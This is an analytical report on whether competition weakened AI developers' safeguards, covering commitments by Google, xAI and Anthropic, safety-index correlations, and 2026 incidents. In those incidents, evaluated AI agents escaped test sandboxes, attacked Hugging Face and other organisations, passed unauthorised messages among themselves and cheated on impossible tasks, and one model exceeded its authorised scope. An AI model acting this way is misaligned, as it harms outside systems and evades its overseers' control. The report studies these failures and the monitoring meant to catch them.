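Google's commitments are vague enough that either side can cite them in the dispute over whether it broke them. In 2023 Google promised reports on all significant new public releases but set no deadline. In 2024 it agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside tests "as appropriate". PauseAI accused it of violating the spirit of the 2024 commitment. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. According to Fortune, they wanted a clear definition of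 deployment, so that Google could not postpone a report by labelling a model experimental.

Google's disclosure got worse, which matters more here than whether it broke a promise. It had published technical reports for Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on the day it announced each model. As with GPT-4.1, the reduced disclosure limited what outsiders could check but is not evidence of less testing. Google said it had tested the model internally before release.

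Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called Google's model card "meager". He saw a race to the bottom in both the card and the reports about OpenAI's testing. The timing is consistent with his view. Meta released Llama 4 in early April with a card that Fortune found about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card at all on 14 April. Within three weeks, three of the largest developers had published less than critics expected. However, no one at Google has said that a rival's launch delayed the report. Companies were also releasing models more often, so they had more reports to write, and each could see that the others were publishing less without penalty.

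Google's other safeguards are harder to track. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers, credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use. However, one of the experts judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. The panel could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement, but this describes oversight at one moment and does not show that it had declined. Google's record therefore contains one clear step back, in reporting, and a framework that became broader and less binding, but it does not show several safeguards weakening together.

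### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the evening of 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described the company as being in "an accelerating race" with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. xAI claimed record benchmark scores but published no system card, an omission that Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI.

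Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes two researchers at rival companies. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such reports. Both men had a competing interest, but anyone could confirm that xAI had not published one. Some critics said that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it had, although the company had not published the results.

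xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On the same day it published a finished version of its safety framework. It had released a draft on 10 February and promised an update within three months, so the update took twice as long as planned. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports tests for misuse, loss of control, weapons-related knowledge, hacking and harmful manipulation.

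Figures for the size of xAI's safety staff are scarce. CNN reported in January 2026 that the team, already small compared with competitors' teams, had lost several members in the weeks before users began generating sexualised images of real people with Grok. By June the Future of Life Institute's panel could find "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". The panel relied on public evidence, and xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so the company may have had more safety staff than the panel could see.

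xAI seems mostly to have lacked safeguards from the start, rather than to have weakened existing ones. The company, founded in 2023, had also released Grok 3 without a system card, so it had no better practice to abandon in July 2025. Its published evaluations and framework improved over the next nine months, though from a very low starting point. The exception is its oversight staff, a small team that shrank over the same period if CNN's report is right.

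Race pressure could still explain why xAI built so few safeguards. It started years behind its rivals, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to put all its resources into catching up. But Musk also dislikes restrictions on what Grok may say, and he might have built just as few without competitors. The record does not show which explanation is right. The distinction may not matter much to the public, because a company missing four safeguards is no safer than one whose four safeguards have weakened. According to the index, xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

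### Anthropic's stronger protections and narrower standard

Anthropic both strengthened and weakened its safeguards, sometimes within days. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two levels it had defined in detail. The ASL-3 deployment standard covers misuse, and Anthropic met it partly with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. The security standard makes the model's weights harder to steal.

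Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do so. It called activating ASL-3 for the model "precautionary and provisional" in a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In its report on the activation, the company explained that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests. It had begun preparing the protections before it needed them, partly to have time to refine them. Anthropic accepted this burden in the middle of a race because of a rule it had written two years earlier.

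On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard had previously required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also exempted all other sophisticated insiders and all other insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the protections) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

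The argument is plausible, but critics objected to the timing. Anthropic changed the requirement a week before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old one. Critics also complained that the policy counted employees with any access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated, and that Anthropic did not reveal how many employees that was. Anthropic never said it would have missed the original standard, and outsiders cannot check whether it would have.

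Anthropic's security nevertheless almost certainly improved in May 2025, because the company moved from the second level to the third. The revision therefore did not erode security, though it left protection weaker than the earlier text had promised. The standard also still covered corporate espionage, which matches the prediction that a racing developer will protect its weights from rivals even when it cuts back elsewhere.

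The revision was Anthropic's second that spring. On 31 March it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, citing unnecessary complexity. Anthropic did not mention a competitor when explaining either change.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic mentioned competitors when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build those measures in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge.

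The policy explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build protections while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists the measures it will take whatever others do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, separately from the measures it thinks the whole industry needs. It writes of the second set that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

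Three further commitments depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections, and will delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

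A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace big, leading groups of researchers, or make them very much faster, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic gave the same reason to the press. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the most direct evidence from any of the three companies, because a senior executive cited competitors as a reason for relaxing a rule and the company wrote that reasoning into the rule itself.

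This is still Anthropic's own account, and blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become a burden. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post announcing the change. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high. Some requirements at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to meet. The post cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have faced both problems, but it could have waited while it solved them.

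Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company was reacting to a loss it expected, which still counts as race pressure, but no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Gizmodo pointed to another possible cause, the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic that same week to loosen its limits on military uses of Claude. But Gizmodo thought the policy change might have been coming anyway, and a complete rewrite of the framework must have taken more than a week. The disputed limits concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which the pledge to pause did not cover.

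The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let it do so if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The new policy describes the old one as applying regardless of what other developers did, which doesn't account for this clause. By this reading, Anthropic had made the pledge conditional on its rivals' actions more than a year before dropping it.

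Williams and Freund see the larger change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong future requirements, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now its initial requirements are weaker, and it will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause on rivals still follows Anthropic's earlier approach.

Their first reaction was negative, because dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have hurt the company, and a published report cannot replace that. They became more favourable on a closer reading, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest limit to a promise that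 nobody would keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have done the company so much harm.

Other critics put more weight on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Anthropic employees had repeatedly told at least one of these observers that the policy bound the company. A promise can help a company recruit staff and reassure governments before anyone tests it, so withdrawing it after the company has benefited is not neutral.

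The new version also adds a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover internal models as well as public ones where Anthropic judges that they add significant risk. Anthropic must also explain why it went ahead. Outside review of the reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, and otherwise Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it.

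Anthropic's rewritten policy is itself a coupling factor, because a single document, approved by one board, lowered future requirements for several safeguards at once. Anthropic moved security against state-level thieves from its own obligations to its recommendations for the industry. It also replaced its threshold for automated AI research with one that is harder to reach, and dropped its commitment to prepare a full safety case at the earlier threshold. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

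The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is good evidence that the race weakens one safeguard, the pledge to pause, which is also the one that most disadvantages a racing company. It is not evidence of co-movement, and companies may have copied one another, as Williams and Freund feared they would.

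### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, six weeks after it gave up the pledge, Anthropic released its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a handful of trusted organisations. The model could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks without human guidance. It had identified thousands of vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic limited access because criminals could have used the same ability, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A successor with additional protections, Claude Fable 5, became available to the general public in June.

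Two months is longer than the seven weeks the median leading model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. A company that always put speed first would have sold the model to everyone who could pay. The decision is the clearest case among these three developers of a company keeping a safeguard during intense competition.

The framework does not explain why Anthropic restricted the model. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. Anthropic's managers restricted the model at their own discretion, just as they had relaxed the pledge in February. Written thresholds are evidently an imperfect guide to how careful a company will be. But this safeguard had no separate governance, and the same managers could decide differently about the next model.

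The restriction also hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's description suggests, the company could wait without losing its place. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows every team's capability takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic could still work with selected customers, and news of a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. A delay by a company that was behind would be stronger evidence that safeguards can withstand a race. So would a delay in training, such as the one Anthropic announced later in 2026.

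### Whether weak safeguards go together

Journalists and critics picked out the few cases above. The AI Safety Index allows a more systematic comparison. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. If weaknesses in a developer's safeguards occur together, companies with poor grades in one domain should have poor grades in the others.

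Three of the index's domains correspond roughly to safeguards tracked in this report. Risk assessment covers evaluation, and safety frameworks cover release thresholds. Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, which is close to the oversight staff safeguard but doesn't measure the number of staff. Security has no equivalent domain because companies disclose too little about how they protect their weights. The table converts letter grades to points on the American scale that the index uses. It also includes information sharing as a check.

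| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | B- (2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) | B- (2.7) |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
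| xAI | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and near 0 if they are unrelated. For risk assessment and safety frameworks, the calculation begins with each company's distance from the average in both domains. The averages are 0.99 and 1.23. Anthropic is 1.31 above the first and 1.47 above the second, and the product of these distances is 1.92. The nine products add up to 8.03. The squared distances add up to 9.25 for risk assessment and 7.76 for safety frameworks, so

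r = 8.03 / √(9.25 × 7.76) = 0.95

The other pairs give similar results.

| Pair of domains | All nine companies | Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and safety frameworks | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Risk assessment and governance | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Safety frameworks and governance | 0.93 | 0.75 |

By these grades, developers that are weak on one safeguard are also weak on the others. Much of this pattern comes from the gap between three leading companies and the rest, but a weaker version remains when those three are left out. The pattern is also weaker among the three leaders, which all have the same grade for risk assessment but range from B to C- for governance.

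With only nine companies, a coefficient of 0.90 is compatible, under the usual statistical assumptions, with a true value anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.98. The grades are also opinions. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and a reviewer who admires a company may mark it up in every domain. The Future of Life Institute also has views of its own, and one of the indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

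A more serious problem is that the grades may measure companies' openness rather than their safety practices. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies had published or told them, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Grades for information sharing correlate with grades in the other three domains at 0.93 to 0.95, at least as closely as those three correlate with one another. A secretive company with excellent tests, firm thresholds and a powerful safety team would get low grades for all three.

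Even perfect grades would be little evidence about the effects of racing. All nine companies are in the race, and a pressure that affects them all equally cannot explain why Anthropic is at the top and Mistral at the bottom, though differences in money, management and national law could. The correlations do support coupling, meaning that something at the company level, most likely management, seems to make the safeguards strong or weak together. Race pressure could act through it.

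The grades also describe safeguards at one point in time, so by themselves they don't show whether safeguards weakened. Mistral could have received its failing grades without ever having had safeguards, and Anthropic's framework, graded B-, could have been better in January. The July edition reports trends only for overall grades. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in winter 2025, four received a lower grade, three kept the same one, and only Meta improved. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Between the two editions, however, the institute added indicators for military work and serious incidents, and the panel gained a new member. Some of the declines may therefore reflect the new indicators, particularly for xAI, which failed the domain that contains both.

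## The test breaches of summer 2026

Accidents in 2026 made several companies publish more about their safeguards. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that a model had entered other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Their explanations show in more detail than the published frameworks how safeguards worked day to day.

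### Four disclosures

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

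Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

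The other cases were smaller. KTVU gives the dates for Meta and Google.

| Company | Date of disclosure | When the breaches happened | Outside systems entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | July | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth case later | January, and from April | Three organisations, and other outside systems in the fourth case |
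| Meta | 5 August | Unclear | One company |
| Google | 18 September | May | Three companies |

According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company it did not name. The Information also reported that the model had altered the company's internal environment, which Meta has not confirmed.

The breaches were more spread out in time than their disclosures. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Google disclosed its May breaches after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. The timing of the announcements therefore reflects when people started looking and is not evidence that safeguards at four companies failed in the same few weeks.

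### OpenAI's safeguards before the attack

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Four protections could have prevented or limited the harm: the test's isolation, the monitoring of the agents, the rules for using models internally, and the staff watching the runs.

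OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI said it had tested and validated this sandbox. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI wrote that its controls had "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time, since some research needed access to outside software.

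The isolation failed as the models became better at defeating it, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had become weaker. The failure also hurt OpenAI. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and read hundreds of stored credentials. In the staff-weeks model, isolation protects outsiders, but here OpenAI had a selfish reason to get it right and still did not. That looks more like a misjudgement than an attempt to save staff time.

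OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, and before the attack it covered many of OpenAI's major training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the attack and revising its monitoring, so the system in use before July might have done worse.

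OpenAI's rules for internal use allowed research to proceed with fewer protections than its products have, and no release threshold stopped the testing of a model that was never going to be released. The company had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but by its own account it still needed to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee as reviewers of the investigation and the remedies, but doesn't mention either in its account of the decision to resume testing.

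The staff had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

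Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that the leaders handling the July incident had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

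This differs from the GPT-4o case, where the complaints were about hurry. By OpenAI's account, the responders in 2026 thought the run could continue, and what one team saw in May did not affect another team's decisions in July. None of the published accounts describes anyone asking to stop the tests and being overruled. The weakness was in communication and authority, which can fail even at a company with plenty of staff.

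### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI does not say that it planned any of the missing protections for these tests and then postponed them. The closest it comes is saying that many of the methods it now uses to improve its models' behaviour were in development well before the attack. That statement is equally consistent with ordinary unfinished work and with work delayed in favour of a product.

OpenAI also cites neither a deadline nor a competitor in its explanation of the attack. It blames the models' learned tendency to cheat and to persist with hopeless tasks, the limited reach of its safeguards, and its own poor handling of early warnings. It says the agents' behaviour resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept in full because agents had been passing messages and reaching the internet since May.

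The test itself contributed to the breaches. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The researchers who built the test had said that some tasks might be impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. A hurried developer might skip removing such tasks because it takes time. But removing them is also technically difficult, because a weakness in a program does not always give an attacker a way in, and finding out whether it does may be as hard as solving the task.

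It was not the outside investigators' job to establish whether haste played a part. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied how the agents behaved. Their terms excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies, and they did not examine how managers had allocated staff or computing power. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 of them. They acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they considered the risk that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. CrowdStrike, a security company that checked OpenAI's main findings, was advising OpenAI at the time.

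A company explaining an accident that could lead to lawsuits or new regulation has little reason to volunteer that it was rushing. OpenAI's silence about competition is therefore weak evidence that competition did not matter.

OpenAI's statements offer some indirect evidence of a conflict between safety and speed. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". It has also said that it is devoting significantly more computing power to reading its models' reasoning. If controls slow research and monitoring uses computing power, any developer that wants results sooner has a reason to keep both to a minimum, whether or not it is racing against rivals.

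A launch date, the usual form of race pressure, also seems to be missing. OpenAI says it was not planning an upcoming release of any of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The restart on 7 July looks hasty, since responders had discovered a serious break-in only two days earlier. But they had fixed the flaw they knew about and believed the danger was over, so they might not have waited longer even without competitors.

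The evidence fits better with a single mistaken belief, that the sandbox would hold. If people at OpenAI believed that, it would have seemed safe to switch off other protections during tests, wasteful to monitor the agents' reasoning, and reasonable to let a run continue after an alert. The belief would then be a common cause of several failures, and it could arise without a race. Rasmussen described the same pattern in factories. Racing could still have caused the mistake if companies are building capable models faster than they can learn what those models can do, but the published accounts do not establish whether it did.

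### A contractor shared by rivals

Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause. Irregular, a start-up that tests frontier models for several developers, had built the environments where they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the first three to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, which neither company knew at the time. In one case, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

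Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had reached outside organisations, or about one in 23,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then searched much more widely and in August found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later confirmed that the same partner had built all four tests. The search found no other cases as serious, but Claude itself carried out the second stage, on 9.2 million transcripts, so that result depends partly on how well the model detected misconduct like its own.

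The first April breach went undiscovered for about three months, and the January breach for about seven. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the breaches either. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, told Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's account largely supports this criticism, since the company began looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The account lists precautions that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the runs in real time, and reading the records more carefully afterwards.

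Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, while Meta pointed to a misconfiguration by its evaluator, which KTVU identifies as Irregular. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and said it had no open issues.

Semafor also lists OpenAI among the companies whose models broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular. That is probably a separate incident, since OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack resulted from an internal evaluation in its research environment. KTVU's summary of Google's case does not mention a contractor. The documented link to Irregular is therefore strongest for Anthropic and Meta, and Irregular's involvement does not explain the largest breach.

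For Anthropic and Meta, though, the shared contractor is a good alternative explanation to the race. If two companies hire the same firm and it leaves both their tests connected to the internet, both can have an accident even if neither is in a hurry. The contractor is the coupling factor, like the technician who services both generators. Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they offer more varied tests and an independent assessment. But when rival developers use the same partner, their failures can be linked even if the partner is independent of each of them.

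A shared contractor does not explain why its customers failed to notice the problem. Racing could lead a company to check a supplier's work less, because checking takes staff time. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, which protected its secrets but not other people's. This fits the prediction that a racing developer protects itself before others. However, a monopolist that cared little about harm to outsiders might have done the same, and Anthropic did not mention a schedule or a competitor in explaining the breaches.

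A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no products, also suggests that such accidents can happen without commercial competition. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The comparison is imperfect because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the case did not involve a failure of isolation.

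### Safeguards switched off on purpose

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately switched off some protections, including the classifiers that block requests for help with dangerous hacking. A careful company without any rivals would do the same, because testers who left these on would learn how well the classifiers work, not what the model can do. A developer needs to know what the model can do to decide what protections a release requires.

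Testing models without their usual protections adds risk. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Anthropic believes the protections on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. It also points out that testing without them is safe only if the test is properly contained. Isolation therefore matters more when the classifiers are off, and a developer that still counts both as layers of protection will overestimate how well protected the test is.

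OpenAI could have run its reasoning monitors on ExploitGym, and Anthropic could have watched its tests in real time, without spoiling the results. Software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would not stop the model from showing what it can do. The need to measure full capability therefore does not explain the missing monitoring, which needs another explanation, such as cost, haste or misplaced confidence in the isolation.

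Two GovAI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, have suggested that the problem goes beyond these tests. They spoke to journalists at a briefing in Washington on 29 September, which Gioino (2026) reported on 2 October in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said that running models with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but he did not name a specific incident. He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model.

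Gioino responds to the claim about missing safeguards by citing the companies' earlier statements. OpenAI had said in July that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and Anthropic had said that its models ran without the monitoring and classifiers it uses for the public. Those statements confirm Chan's description of the tests, but the companies explained that they needed to measure what a model can do, a reason he did not address in the quoted remarks.

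Another case supports him better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August. The company's bioweapon classifiers, one of its main ASL-3 protections, were introduced in May 2025 but did not cover these chats until April 2026. The gap existed from the start, so it is not an example of competition later weakening a safeguard. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy requires the report in which the company disclosed the gap.

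## The pauses and delays of August to December 2026

In the months after the summer's breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed some of their most important training, even though releases of new models did not slow. This suggests that race pressure does not settle every decision about safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks of Gemini 4 Argon, and thezvi, in *AI #192*, thought Carbon looked like a large leap. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

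### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) links OpenAI's earlier pause to the attack on Hugging Face.

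OpenAI began a broader pause in September, covering training, evaluation and the use of software tools by its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, traces the pause to an internal model that got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Stopping the evaluations removed the risk of another escape during a test, but OpenAI also learned less about its models for a while.

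OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A bad test result therefore stopped a launch, as a release threshold is supposed to do. By contrast, the fallback plan for GPT-4o in May 2024 would have launched a different version on the same date.

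OpenAI filled the gap in its range with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it pitched as approaching Astra's quality, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. The successor to the shelved model arrived less than two months later.

### Anthropic's postponed training

At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Like OpenAI's pauses, these steps followed breaches.

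The next delay became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its sale of shares. The company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It also warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times reports.

Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would wait longer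 if it was not satisfied in January. Small-scale research continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The restricted computing clusters and the transfer of well over 100 technical employees to safety and security work were part of the same effort. Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that block misuse improve. That would explain how Fable 5.2 could still come out in November.

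Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to run internally. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

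The measures fall unevenly across the four safeguards.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market; a pause interrupted other tests | Two more weeks to study each new frontier model; a halt to external hacking tests |
| Security | Two training pauses while the company improved its controls | Restricted clusters; pretraining delayed to protect the weights |
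| Release thresholds | A launch cancelled over a bad result | General release of new advanced models on hold |
| Oversight staff | Three safety researchers dismissed | Engineers moved to safety work |

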